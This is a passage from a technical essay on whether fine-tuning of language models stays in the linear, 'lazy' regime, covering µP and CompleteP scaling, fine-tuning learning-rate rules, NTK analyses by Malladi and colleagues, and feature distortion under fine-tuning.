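Some developers choose a scaling rule that keeps features changing at every width, mostly to save money. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) worked out one such rule, µP, for Adam and used it to tune large models cheaply. Under standard scaling, a learning rate that works well for a small model may work badly for a large one, and searching at full size can be too expensive. Under µP, training goes much the same way at every width, so developers can search on a small model and use the settings they find on a large one.

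The Chinese company Meituan used a method of this kind to train its large language model LongCat-Flash. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers searched for the best starting variances and learning rates for each layer on a model of width 768, then transferred these settings to a model of width 6,144. They trained the base model on about 20 trillion tokens. They took their scaling rules from work by Everett and colleagues. Haas and colleagues note that the version Everett and colleagues recommended combines µP's learning rates with standard starting weights, and differs from µP only in giving the readout larger starting weights.

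*Toto 2.0* (2026) describes a family of time-series forecasting models that use u-µP, a variant of µP that also keeps numbers within a range that suits the hardware. The developers tuned hyperparameters on a 10-million-parameter model and used them for all five target sizes without retuning.

µP does not always win. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) compares it with default settings in models of about 10 million to 500 million parameters that process records of user activity. µP made the best learning rate steadier, so that it varied by a factor of two across sizes instead of five, but the default settings reached a lower loss at every size. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites findings that transfer works mainly early in training unless developers adjust weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards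 zero. That is a reminder that theorems about a fixed number of steps may not describe a run over trillions of tokens.

A model's stated parameterization is evidence of how its developers intended it to train, but it can't replace measuring the model's features. Still, µP and standard scaling with cross-entropy both suggest that features change during pretraining.

### Laziness can also come from depth

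A network that avoids laziness as it widens may still drift into it as it deepens. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, studied this in transformers, where each block computes a correction and adds it to the list of numbers passing through the model:

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + L^(−s) F(h_ℓ).

Here ℓ numbers the blocks, L is the depth, and s sets how strongly each block's correction shrinks as the model gets deeper. Earlier work had favoured either s = ½ or s = 1.

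Dey and colleagues call a layer lazy with respect to some of the weights below it if, as the network grows, changing those weights affects the layer as it would in the linearized model. In their toy network of width 1, each block multiplies its input by two weights, F(h) = w₂w₁h. For the whole network to change by the same amount at any depth L, each weight must move by about L^(s−1). Moving one weight at a time changes the block's output by L^(−s) × L^(s−1) = 1/L. The nonlinear part of the change, which comes from moving both weights at once, is L^(−s) × L^(2s−2) = L^(s−2).

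The ratio of the nonlinear part to the linear part is therefore L^(s−1). With s = ½, the ratio is one tenth at 100 layers and keeps shrinking as depth increases, so each block becomes lazy. The ratio does not depend on depth when s = 1, the parameterization that Dey and colleagues call CompleteP.

In this setting, laziness means only that each block responds nearly linearly to its own weights. With s = ½, the blocks' small corrections still add up to a change in the features that does not vanish as depth increases. Finding that some part of a model is nearly linear in its weights therefore doesn't establish the second premise, that its representations stay fixed.

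Dey and colleagues trained language models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers. At the largest size, CompleteP reached a given loss with 11.8% less computation than µP in a 32-layer model, and with 34.4% less in a narrower model with 179 layers. The rule with s = ½ was less efficient than µP in both cases. These differences don't measure the effect of laziness alone, since Dey and colleagues attribute the growing gap in deep models to learning rates that no longer suit those models under µP. They still give developers a practical reason to prefer a rule that avoids laziness.

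### What a fine-tuning step does to a feature

Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so developers don't choose the variance of the initial weights. They mainly choose the learning rate, and whether features keep changing in wider models depends on how that rate falls as the width n grows.

Consider a hidden layer that computes z̄ = Wz, with n inputs and n outputs. The gradient for the weight Wᵢⱼ is gᵢzⱼ, where gᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with output feature i. Adam roughly cancels the size of each gradient and keeps its sign, so a step with learning rate η is approximately

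ΔWᵢⱼ = −η sign(gᵢ) sign(zⱼ).

Feature i therefore changes by

Σⱼ ΔWᵢⱼ zⱼ = −η sign(gᵢ) Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

Each weight's change has the same sign as its input, so all n terms in the sum are positive and the feature changes by about ηn times the average size of an activation. A theorem in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) states that η must be proportional to 1/n if full fine-tuning is to change features by an amount that neither explodes nor vanishes as n grows.

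Suppose activations have an average size of 1 and the learning rate is 0.00001. At width 4,096, one step moves each weight by 0.00001 and each feature by about 0.04. At width 16,384, the same learning rate would move each feature by about 0.16. Cutting the rate to a quarter brings that back to about 0.04 and moves each weight by 0.0000025. The wider model's features then change as much as the narrower model's, even though each of its weights moves a quarter as far.

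By the same algebra, training changes the features of inputs unlike the training example less. For another input z′, the sum becomes Σⱼ sign(zⱼ) z′ⱼ. This is still of order n if the two inputs produce similar activations, but if their activations are unrelated, positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum is typically around √n. With a learning rate proportional to 1/n, the features of the unrelated input then change by only about 1/√n. Greater width would therefore reduce spillover onto unrelated inputs, but not onto inputs that the model represents much like the training data. A harmful request and an ordinary instruction are both requests to a chat model, so it is not at all clear that their activations are unrelated.

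The theorem relies on strong simplifications. It treats Adam as a sign rule without momentum, computes the loss on one example, considers a single layer with a fixed input, and holds the number of steps constant as width grows. Chen and colleagues tested their theory mainly by varying LoRA rank within individual models, so their experiments support the predictions about rank much more directly than the prediction about width.

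LoRA's usual setup, which starts the matrix A at random values and B at zero, follows a different rule. In wide models of a given rank, the change in a feature per step grows as η²n, because the layer's output depends on the product of A and B, and both change. Keeping that change constant requires η to fall as 1/√n. If B starts random and A starts at zero, with no rank-dependent multiplier, Chen and colleagues get the 1/n rule again.

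### The learning rates people actually use

To test whether practice follows the theory, we need learning rates that somebody tuned on models of several widths. Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*, a guide for users of the company's fine-tuning service, Tinker, estimates the best rate as

0.00005 × M × (2000 / hidden size)^P.

The hidden size is the width, M is 10 for LoRA and 1 for full fine-tuning, and P is 0.781 for Meta's Llama models and 0.0775 for Alibaba's Qwen models. For Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA and a hidden size of 4,096, the formula gives 0.0005 × (2000/4096)^0.781 = 0.0002856, which matches the value printed in Thinking Machines' *Sweep case study*.

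For a model four times as wide, the formula multiplies the learning rate by 4^(−0.781), or 0.34, in the Llama family and by 4^(−0.0775), or 0.90, in the Qwen family. The table compares these factors with the two theoretical rules. Its last two columns give the change in a feature per step, relative to the narrower model, that the ηn and η²n formulas predict.

| Rule for the learning rate | Factor on the rate at 4× width | Feature change per step, full fine-tuning | Feature change per step, usual LoRA |
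|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/n | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Proportional to 1/√n | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| Fitted to Llama | 0.34 | 1.4 | 0.46 |
| Fitted to Qwen | 0.90 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

For full fine-tuning, both fitted rules imply that features change more per step in a wider model. For the change to shrink as 1/√n, as the lazy regime requires, the learning rate would have to fall as 1/(n√n). At four times the width, the learning rate would have to be multiplied by 0.125, and neither family's rule reduces it nearly that much.

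The LoRA column is less clear-cut. The change per step falls slightly faster than 1/√n with the Llama exponent, as expected from the inference, but grows with n with the Qwen exponent. Taken at face value, the calculation implies that LoRA fine-tuning is lazy in Llama models and the opposite of lazy in Qwen models.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that the company fitted its learning-rate rule to sweeps on 14 Llama and Qwen models, all using one instruction dataset. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning regardless of width, whereas the theory of Chen and colleagues predicts that the two rates fall at different speeds as width grows. Thinking Machines' own derivation predicts a ratio of 64 at a hidden size of 4,096, and the company concluded that it had no adequate explanation for the observed ratio. If Chen and colleagues' theory gets this ratio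 wrong, its estimate of how far LoRA moves a feature may be wrong too.

The exponents are also uncertain. The fourteen models come from two families and cover only a few widths in each, and the wider models usually differ in depth and training data as well. The loss can also be so flat near its minimum that the best learning rate is hard to locate. In Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 09*, raising the rate from 0.0004 to 0.001 changed the test loss of Nemotron Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, by only about 0.2%. The company also documents a second rule for full fine-tuning, *tinker_cookbook.hyperparam_utils.get_full_finetune_lr_multiplier*, which makes the rate proportional to one over the square root of the number of parameters. At a fixed depth, the number of parameters grows roughly as n², so the rate scales as about 1/n.

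None of these recommendations cuts the learning rate steeply enough to freeze a wide model's features by itself. I would put more weight on the absence of such a rule for full fine-tuning than on any particular exponent.

That conclusion is about single steps, and the total change over a run also depends on the number of steps, how the learning rate declines, and whether successive updates reinforce one another or cancel. We also can't infer from a learning rate chosen to minimize loss on the new data what happens to a disposition that those data never test.

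Fine-tuning might still be close to lazy because a pretrained model often starts with a fairly small residual, and κ in the criterion from Chizat and colleagues is proportional to that residual. If the model can fit the new data by moving its weights only a short distance, its linearization may describe the change well at any width.

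## When fine-tuning a pretrained language model behaves like a linear model

The original theorems about wide networks assume random starting weights and plain gradient descent, so they do not cover fine-tuning, which starts from pretrained weights and usually uses Adam.

The kernel can be defined without either assumption. Theorists call the kernel of an actual network, pretrained or not, its empirical NTK. This kernel describes fine-tuning only if it stays roughly constant while the weights change.

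Kernels seem to change less as training goes on. In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues tracked the kernel of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, over 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The kernel changed quickly at first and came close to its final form within 30 epochs. From then on, the network trained roughly like a linear model on tangent features it had already learned.

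In another run, they switched at epoch 50 to adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. The kernel changed again, though only slightly compared with the early change, and settled into a different form, so its final form depended on the training objective. Fine-tuning also changes the objective, so we should expect it to change a pretrained model's kernel, but less than pretraining did.

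### Two conditions and a kernel for Adam

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) extended NTK theory to pretrained weights and to Adam. It followed up a result by Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, who found that kernel regression with the empirical NTK came within six percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning on several image-recognition tasks.

Malladi and colleagues define kernel behaviour in fine-tuning by two conditions. The first, "linearization", is that the change in the output at each step is close to the gradient of the output times the change in the weights. The second, "fixed features", is that the gradient on any input is nearly the same after training as before. "Features" here means these gradients, also called tangent features, not the activations of the hidden layers.

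For plain gradient descent, the conditions together give a one-step version of the earlier kernel equation. If step t trains on the input xₜ, the output on any other input x changes by

f_t(x) − f_{t−1}(x) ≈ −η χₜ K(x, xₜ),

where χₜ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For cross-entropy, χ is the error signal p − y, which is the residual with its sign reversed.

Adam needs a different kernel, because early in a run with a small learning rate it keeps little more than the sign of each weight's gradient. Replacing the training example's gradient by its sign gives

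K_sign(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)),

and the output changes by about −η sign(χₜ) K_sign(x, xₜ).

This kernel is not symmetric. Suppose the output's gradient is (3, 1) on x and (2, −1) on x′. The ordinary kernel is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 in both directions. With the sign rule, training on x′ moves the output on x by 3 − 1 = 2 units, but training on x moves the output on x′ by 2 − 1 = 1 unit.

Plain gradient descent takes small steps when the model is nearly right, because χ is small. The sign rule uses only the sign of χ, so its steps are as large for a nearly right model as for a badly wrong one. A small residual therefore doesn't keep Adam's steps small unless the developer also lowers the learning rate.

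In the experiments, fine-tuning with the sign rule reached about the same accuracy as with Adam. But the approximation covers only early training. Malladi and colleagues cite work by Littwin and Yang, who found that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large.

### A theorem for tasks the model can nearly do

Malladi and colleagues proved that fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour on tasks they call natural. A task is natural if, on every example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the pretrained model's output (χ) tends to zero as the model gets wider. An infinitely wide pretrained model would therefore solve the task perfectly without fine-tuning.

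This is only plausible if the task resembles pretraining. Their experiments use RoBERTa, which was pretrained to fill in missing words. To classify a film review, they append "It was" and a blank, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". A pretrained model can often classify reviews this way without further training. If they instead attach a new readout with random weights, the model's initial predictions are no better than chance, and χ does not vanish at any width.

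The proof uses Yang and Hu's classification of infinite-width limits. If χ shrinks as some power of 1/n, each gradient step has the same effect as a step with an ordinary residual and a learning rate smaller by that power. This reduction moves a network that was learning features into the kernel regime. The outputs change only in proportion to χ, so the residual stays small and the argument applies again at the next step. For Adam, the proof requires the assumption that the fine-tuning learning rate shrinks in proportion to χ. Malladi and colleagues support this assumption by noting that the best fine-tuning rates are lower than pretraining rates in practice.

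The small network from the earlier sections shows why the residual matters. With the multiplier 1/n, one training step had raised its output from 0 to 1. Half its units then had weights of size 1.5 and the other half had weights of size 0.5. Treat that as the pretrained network, and take one more step at the same learning rate, n/2, with residual r. Each aⱼ moves by r wⱼ/2 and each wⱼ by r aⱼ/2, so the output changes by

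1.25r + 0.25r².

The linearized model gives only the first term.

| Residual r | Linear part | Part that linearization misses | Missed part relative to linear part | Movement of each weight, relative to its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.000025 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.0025 | 2% | 5% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 20% | 50% |
| −2 | −2.5 | 1 | 40% | 100% |

The width n does not appear in the table. Once a network has learned features in pretraining, making the residual smaller makes the next step more linear, but making the network wider does not. Malladi and colleagues find the same pattern in a three-layer linear network, where the missed term is proportional to χ² times the current output. They state in an appendix that a model that learned features in pretraining will not show kernel behaviour when fine-tuned on a task that is not natural.

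The third premise therefore needs more than width. It needs wide models to start out nearly right on the fine-tuning data.

The theorem does not support the fourth premise either, because tiny changes to many features can together account for much of the change in output, as they did in lazy training from random weights. In their three-layer example, Malladi and colleagues freeze the readout and train only the layers beneath it. Fine-tuning on a natural task still shows kernel behaviour, even though all of the change in output comes from the hidden layers.

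### Fourteen tests on a small model

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters and a width of 768, on 14 language tasks. These included judging sentiment, sorting questions by type and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each task they drew five training sets, with 16 or 64 examples per class.

They set three thresholds by hand:

- The kernel "solves" a task if kernel regression reaches at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning.
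- Linearization holds if the linearized model, given the weights that ordinary fine-tuning found, achieves at least 50% of the improvement that fine-tuning achieved.
- Fixed features holds if the entries of the kernel change by less than 2.0 on average, relative to their starting values.

The kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning showed kernel behaviour on 8. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, kernel regression with 16 examples per class was 88.3% accurate and fine-tuning 89.0%.

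The next table gives accuracy on six of the tasks, using Adam and 64 examples per class. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of the improvement reproduced with the linearized model.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Linearized | Fine-tuned | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 79.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 93% |
| MR (sentiment) | 71.9% | 85.0% | 86.0% | 93% |
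| SST-5 (sentiment, five grades) | 32.6% | 42.9% | 48.5% | 65% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 51.2% | 60.4% | 74.2% | 40% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 48.1% | 55.1% | 67.9% | 35% |
| SNLI (the same question, other data) | 49.8% | 56.9% | 76.9% | 26% |

The linear model describes fine-tuning well for two-way sentiment classification. For the tasks at the bottom of the table, most of the improvement from fine-tuning depended on effects that the linear model leaves out. With 16 examples per class, the linearized model's accuracy on MNLI was 43.6%, lower than the pretrained model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

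The thresholds are lenient. A model can pass the linearization test even if half its improvement is nonlinear, and it can pass the fixed-features test even if its kernel entries change by 150% on average. Fine-tuning on MNLI and SNLI passed the fixed-features test but failed the linearization test, so the kernel threshold does little to separate linear from nonlinear fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues say they chose the thresholds for ease of presentation and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

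How closely the kernel matched fine-tuning depended heavily on the prompt. Replacing the prompt with a new readout widened the gap between them to as much as 16 points on tasks where it had been about 3, even though the new readout was first fitted by linear probing. Removing the words "It was" from the SST-2 prompt barely affected fine-tuning, which still reached 88.1%, but cut the kernel's accuracy from 88.3% to 78.3%. The wording of the input can therefore change how linearly a model learns a task, even when its accuracy after fine-tuning stays about the same.

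Malladi and colleagues also trace most failures to the prompts. For TREC, which sorts questions into six types, the prompt puts only a colon between the question and the blank. With 64 examples per class, the kernel reached 77.8% and fine-tuning reached 93.2%. For MNLI and SNLI, the prompt puts "Maybe" between two sentences, which often makes the text ungrammatical. They proposed these explanations after seeing the results, and they admit that the sentence-pair tasks pose "a deeper mystery".

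The evidence does not fully fit the theorem. Fine-tuning was not linear on MNLI and SNLI, even though the pretrained model was well above chance on both. On Subj, which separates subjective from objective sentences, the pretrained model was close to chance, but the kernel matched fine-tuning and fine-tuning showed kernel behaviour. A small starting residual therefore seems to have been neither necessary nor sufficient for kernel behaviour in a model of this size.

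The residual also did not clearly shrink with width. Malladi and colleagues compared the average size of χ in RoBERTa-base and in RoBERTa-large, whose width is 1,024. From the base model to the large one, it fell on four of nine tasks, stayed the same on two and rose on three. All the values lay between 0.25 and 0.56, out of a maximum of 1. The comparison is rough, because RoBERTa-large is also deeper and only a third wider, but it gives little support to the assumption behind the theorem.

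More data sometimes made fine-tuning less linear. On MNLI, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by 6.2 points with 16 examples per class, 8.3 with 64 and 11.0 with 512, but on TREC the gap shrank as data increased. Even the largest of these training sets is far smaller than those developers typically use to turn a base model into a chat model.

The learning rate can also push fine-tuning out of the linear regime, even when a linear solution is available. The kernel solved AG News, a task of sorting articles by topic, but fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have produced it, but the most accurate rate was larger. Developers choose learning rates for accuracy, so they have no reason to stay in the linear regime.

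### Reversing a disposition leaves a large residual

The natural-task condition covers fine-tuning a model on answers it was already close to giving, so it does not cover training that reverses one of the model's tendencies.

Suppose someone fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which refuses almost all harmful requests, on examples of compliance. The model assigns very low probability to the openings of those examples, so p − y is close to −1 at those tokens. A wider model that refuses more reliably would start with a residual even closer to −1, so greater capability makes this kind of task less natural. The same is true when a developer tries to train out a fault that a model shows reliably.

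In the small network, reversal means changing the output from 1 to −1. Even with very small steps, gradient descent does not behave linearly here. It reduces the weights in the stronger half of the network from 1.5 to 0.5 and increases those in the weaker half from 0.5 to 1.5. Every weight changes by 1, however many units the network has.

The theorem is more reassuring about fine-tuning on ordinary data. Over a fixed number of steps, the output on every input, including those outside the training set, changes in proportion to χ. If wider models start with smaller residuals on ordinary instructions, training on those instructions should disturb their other behaviour less. But the Llama model stopped refusing many requests after training on such data, so at eight billion parameters the protection was far from complete.

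None of this proves that reversing a disposition is nonlinear in practice. Fine-tuning took RoBERTa from near chance to almost 90% accuracy on Subj while behaving roughly linearly, which the theorem would not have led us to expect. But none of the 14 tasks required the model to abandon a behaviour it had been trained to show, so the experiments do not test the case most relevant to dispositions.

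### Forcing fine-tuning to stay linear

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) instead add a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², to the loss. The penalty pulls the weights θ back towards their pretrained values θ₀, and λ sets how strong the pull is.

For squared loss and very small steps, they prove that after training for a time t

‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2LR (1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

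Here R is the model's starting error on the training data, and L limits how fast its outputs can change as the weights move. The loss pushes the weights away from θ₀ at a speed of at most 2LR, and the penalty pulls them back at a speed of λ times their distance from θ₀. The two balance at a distance of 2LR/λ, so the weights never get further than that. Without the penalty, the bound is 2LRt, which grows with training time t and matches the result of Chizat and colleagues for a model with no rescaling.

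They then bound the gap between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of the linearized model:

gap ≤ 2L²R (4L′R/λ + 1)(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ),

where L′ limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. This is a weaker guarantee than the bound on distance, because it keeps growing with t. A stronger penalty doesn't bring it to zero either. When λ is very large, the bound is close to 2L²Rt. The proof compares a network trained with the penalty to a linearized network trained without it, so a very strong penalty simply holds the first network still while the second goes on learning.

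Both bounds grow with the starting error R, and the penalty that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues recommend is proportional to R. Fine-tuning that reverses a disposition would therefore need a stronger penalty to stay linear than fine-tuning on an easy task, and a stronger penalty also makes the new behaviour harder to learn.

They tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base with rank-8 LoRA. They used cross-entropy and a version of Adam, which the theorems do not cover, and applied the penalty only to weights for which moving further from θ₀ would have raised the loss. The table gives some of their results on SST-2.

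| Penalty λ | Distance moved | Gap from linearized model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.397 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.520 | 3.217 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3% |

The penalty reduced the movement of the weights much more than the gap in outputs. At λ = 50, the weights moved less than an eighth as far as they did without a penalty, but the gap fell by only 39%. Weaker penalties reduced the movement but made the gap larger. As λ rose from 0 to 50 on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the distance the weights moved fell from 0.960 to 0.280 and the gap fell from 1.47 to 1.06, again with some reversals. Accuracy dropped by about five points at λ = 50 but hardly changed at λ = 10. The measurements come from a single point in training and don't establish how small a gap would count as linear.

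The linear view had some predictive use. Before fine-tuning, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the kernel from 32 training examples and its condition number, roughly the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. When they trained the same set of weights on four datasets, accuracy was higher on datasets with lower condition numbers, ranging from 73.25% on CoLA to 89.49% on IMDb film reviews. When they used one dataset and varied which weights they trained, the condition number predicted accuracy poorly.

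Rahimi Afzal and colleagues read the results of Malladi and colleagues as confirming that linearization "does not always appear in fine-tuning", so they add the penalty. Their theorems are about fine-tuning with that penalty, so they can't establish the third premise for models fine-tuned in the usual way.

### How far larger models depart from linearity

RoBERTa-base is small by current standards. More recently, Kowsher and Chen (2026) measured how much fine-tuning changed LLaMA-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, they propose saving memory by computing gradients through only some of the tokens in each training example. They use NTK theory to choose the tokens, and they made the measurement to check that the theory applies.

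On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even full fine-tuning changed each group of weights by an average of less than 1.1% of its original size. The matrices that carry content through the attention layers changed most, by 0.9% to 1.1%. The readout changed by only about 0.24%, less than most of the hidden weights did. This suggests that fine-tuning did not mainly adjust the readout, although the size of a weight change is an imperfect guide to its effect.

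Kowsher and Chen warn that small weight changes are only indirect evidence of linearity, so they also compared the inner products of hidden activations between pairs of inputs, before and after training through the last 100 tokens. They measured the similarity with kernel alignment, which is 1 if the two sets are proportional. Alignment was above 0.95 on BoolQ at every depth and position they checked. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it was between 0.92 and 0.97, and nearly all the change came in the first of four epochs.

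These results support the second premise more directly than any of the RoBERTa results, since they concern the representations themselves. But alignment can stay high despite real changes. Suppose one direction in the kernel has strength 10 and another has strength 1. If training replaces the weaker direction with a completely new one of equal strength, the alignment is still 100/101, or about 0.99. Kowsher and Chen find that a few directions dominate the kernels of the models they tested, so high alignment could miss similar changes there. They conclude that their measurements support a local linear approximation but "do not establish exact laziness".

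Small changes in the weights also did not prevent accuracy from falling on other tests. After full fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy rose from 44% to 73% on that test but fell by an average of 6.6 percentage points on four others. With training through only the last 100 tokens, the average fall was 1.5 points. The alignment figures come from this gentler procedure, so they may overstate how stable the representations are under ordinary full fine-tuning.

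*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) concludes that CLIP models, which match images with text, do not fine-tune in the linear regime. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard fine-tuned three CLIP models on eight image-classification tasks, then inserted the resulting weight changes into the linearized models. Accuracy fell significantly for every model.

Their published averages imply that ordinary fine-tuning raised the smallest model's accuracy from 48% to about 93%, but only to about 70% when they linearized the result. The largest model went from 64% to about 96%, or about 84% when linearized. The linearized versions kept roughly 47% and 61% of the improvement. By the 50% threshold that Malladi and colleagues used, only the largest model's fine-tuning would count as linear, so the classification depends heavily on the threshold researchers choose.

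The larger CLIP model was closer to linear, as the inference predicts. But it also started with higher accuracy, so a smaller residual to fit could explain the difference just as well as greater size.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also trained linearized models, instead of only linearizing models after ordinary fine-tuning. Their accuracy on single tasks was about 90% for the smallest model and 95% for the largest, close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The linear model therefore contained good solutions, though they differed from those that ordinary fine-tuning had found.

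They tested deliberate forgetting by fine-tuning these models on a task and subtracting the resulting weight change from the pretrained weights. The edited model had to keep 95% of the pretrained model's accuracy on ImageNet, a general image-recognition test. In the largest model, this lowered average accuracy on the targeted tasks from 64.4% to 18.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 7.9% with linearized fine-tuning. The linearized model lost more of the targeted ability even though its tangent features could not change, so staying in the linear regime does not by itself protect a behaviour from deliberate removal.

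## Whether fine-tuning changes the readout or the representations

The fourth premise is that fine-tuning changes a model's readout but not its representations. So far, "readout" has meant the last layer V, which is the narrow sense. In the broad sense, it means any linear combination of fixed features, such as the tangent features.

Lazy training changes only the readout if "readout" is meant broadly, as the coefficients that multiply the tangent features. Those coefficients are the changes to the weights in every layer, which is how half of the change in output in the worked example could come through the hidden weights. Concluding that only the last layer changes because wide networks "only fit a linear model" confuses this broad meaning with the narrow one. Taken literally, the fourth premise is false even in the regime that is supposed to support it.

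### How much of the kernel belongs to the last layer

The kernel K of a network with one hidden layer is the sum of K_readout, which comes from the readout weights, and K_hidden, which comes from the hidden weights. Freezing the hidden weights would leave only K_readout. If σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the weights start as standard normal draws, then in a wide network K_readout(x, x) and K_hidden(x, x) each equal half the squared length of x. The readout weights therefore account for half of an example's influence on the network's output on that example.

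In deeper networks its share is smaller. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, give a recursion for infinitely wide ReLU networks. For an input paired with itself, going from L to L + 1 layers of weights gives

K_{L+1} = K_L/2 + c/2^L,

where c depends only on the input and the last term comes from the new readout. The solution is K_L = Lc/2^(L−1), of which the readout contributes c/2^(L−1), or a fraction 1/L. With 32 layers, that is about 3%. Transformers have a different architecture, so the fraction need not carry over, but nothing here suggests that the last layer should dominate.

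The split can be quite different for two different inputs, x and x′. K_hidden contains the factor x·x′, which is zero when the inputs are orthogonal. Each training step on x adds a multiple of x to wⱼ, so in this case it leaves wⱼ·x′ unchanged. Training on x can then change the output for x′ only through the readout, at any width. An input that the fine-tuning data do not cover can therefore keep its features and still get a new output.

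### Features that stay put while the output changes

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) built a theory on this asymmetry in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They studied a two-layer linear network, f(x) = v·Bx, with a well-pretrained feature matrix B and a new readout v that starts at zero or at random values. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data but not those of inputs orthogonal to it, an effect they call feature distortion. A readout that fits the changed features is then wrong for the unchanged ones.

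A network with one feature shows the effect. Each input is a pair of numbers, and the feature starts as their sum, which is also the correct answer. The network multiplies the feature by v, which starts at 0. The only training example is (1, 0), with target 1. If only v can change, it rises to 1 and the network is correct on every input. If the feature weights B can change too, gradient descent with very small steps keeps b² − v² constant, where b is the feature's value at (1, 0). Training then stops at v = 0.79 and b = 1.27, whose product is 1. The feature's value at (0, 1) is still 1, so the output there is 0.79 instead of 1.

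A developer who fine-tunes a chat model usually keeps the model's existing readout. The lower half of the table covers this case, where v starts at 1 and the target for (1, 0) changes from 1 to 3.

| Starting readout and target | What training changes | Final readout | Feature of (1, 0) | Feature of (0, 1) | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0, target 1 | Readout only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
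| v = 0, target 1 | Both layers | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| v = 1, target 3 | Readout only | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| v = 1, target 3 | Both layers | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.73 |

The old output on (0, 1) was 1, so freezing the features makes the spillover worse in the last two rows. A network with one feature cannot fit the new example without changing everything else, though a model with thousands of features has much more freedom to avoid this. But even if the fourth premise were true, it would not by itself protect a model's behaviour on uncovered inputs.

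Kumar and colleagues proved that when the pretrained features are nearly perfect and the readout starts far from the right one, the fine-tuned model's error on shifted data stays above zero throughout training. Their proof uses infinitesimally small steps, so lowering the learning rate does not remove the error.

In tests on image classifiers, training the whole network gave an average accuracy of 85.1% on images like the training data, compared with 82.9% for training only the readout. Training only the readout did better on ten test sets with a different kind of image, such as photographs when the training images were sketches, at 66.2% compared with 59.3%. Training the readout first and then the whole network did best on both kinds of test, at 85.7% and 68.9%.

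Direct measurements of features fit the theory less well. In a classifier of animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of image by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167. The unfamiliar features moved less, as predicted, but only by about 11%, so these images were far from orthogonal to the training data.

### Small feature changes can do most of the work

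Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, took the analysis to language models. For a classifier V h(x) plus a constant for each class, they split the empirical kernel into

P(x, x′) = (h(x)·h(x′) + 1) I and F(x, x′) = V J(x) J(x′)ᵀ Vᵀ.

I is the identity matrix, and J(x) holds the derivatives of the features with respect to the hidden weights. P is the part from the last layer, and F is the part from everything beneath it. In the linearized model, one pass of gradient descent changes the features by

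Δh(x) = η Σᵢ J(x) J(xᵢ)ᵀ Vᵀ δᵢ,

where δᵢ is the residual on example i.

V appears once in this formula but twice in F. If V becomes ten times larger, the features change ten times as much per step, and the resulting change in the output is a hundred times as large. The features therefore change only a tenth as much for the same change in output.

Features that barely move during fine-tuning can still account for more of the change in output than the readout does. In one example, a single feature h = 1 and its readout v are both trained to raise the output vh by 1 in the linearized model. If v starts at 1, the feature moves by 0.5 and accounts for half of the change in output. If v starts at 10, the feature moves by only 0.099 but accounts for 99% of the change.

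Tomihari and Sato found the same pattern in RoBERTa-base, the model that Malladi and colleagues used. The table gives their results on BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions. Each run begins with a new random readout of size 0.795.

| BoolQ | Readout only | Whole network | Readout first, then whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.7% | 78.7% | 79.0% |
| Final size of readout | 12.7 | 0.798 | 12.7 |
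| Distance features moved | 0 | 22.3 | 2.31 |
| Hidden weights' initial share of output change | 0 | 0.21 | 0.99 |

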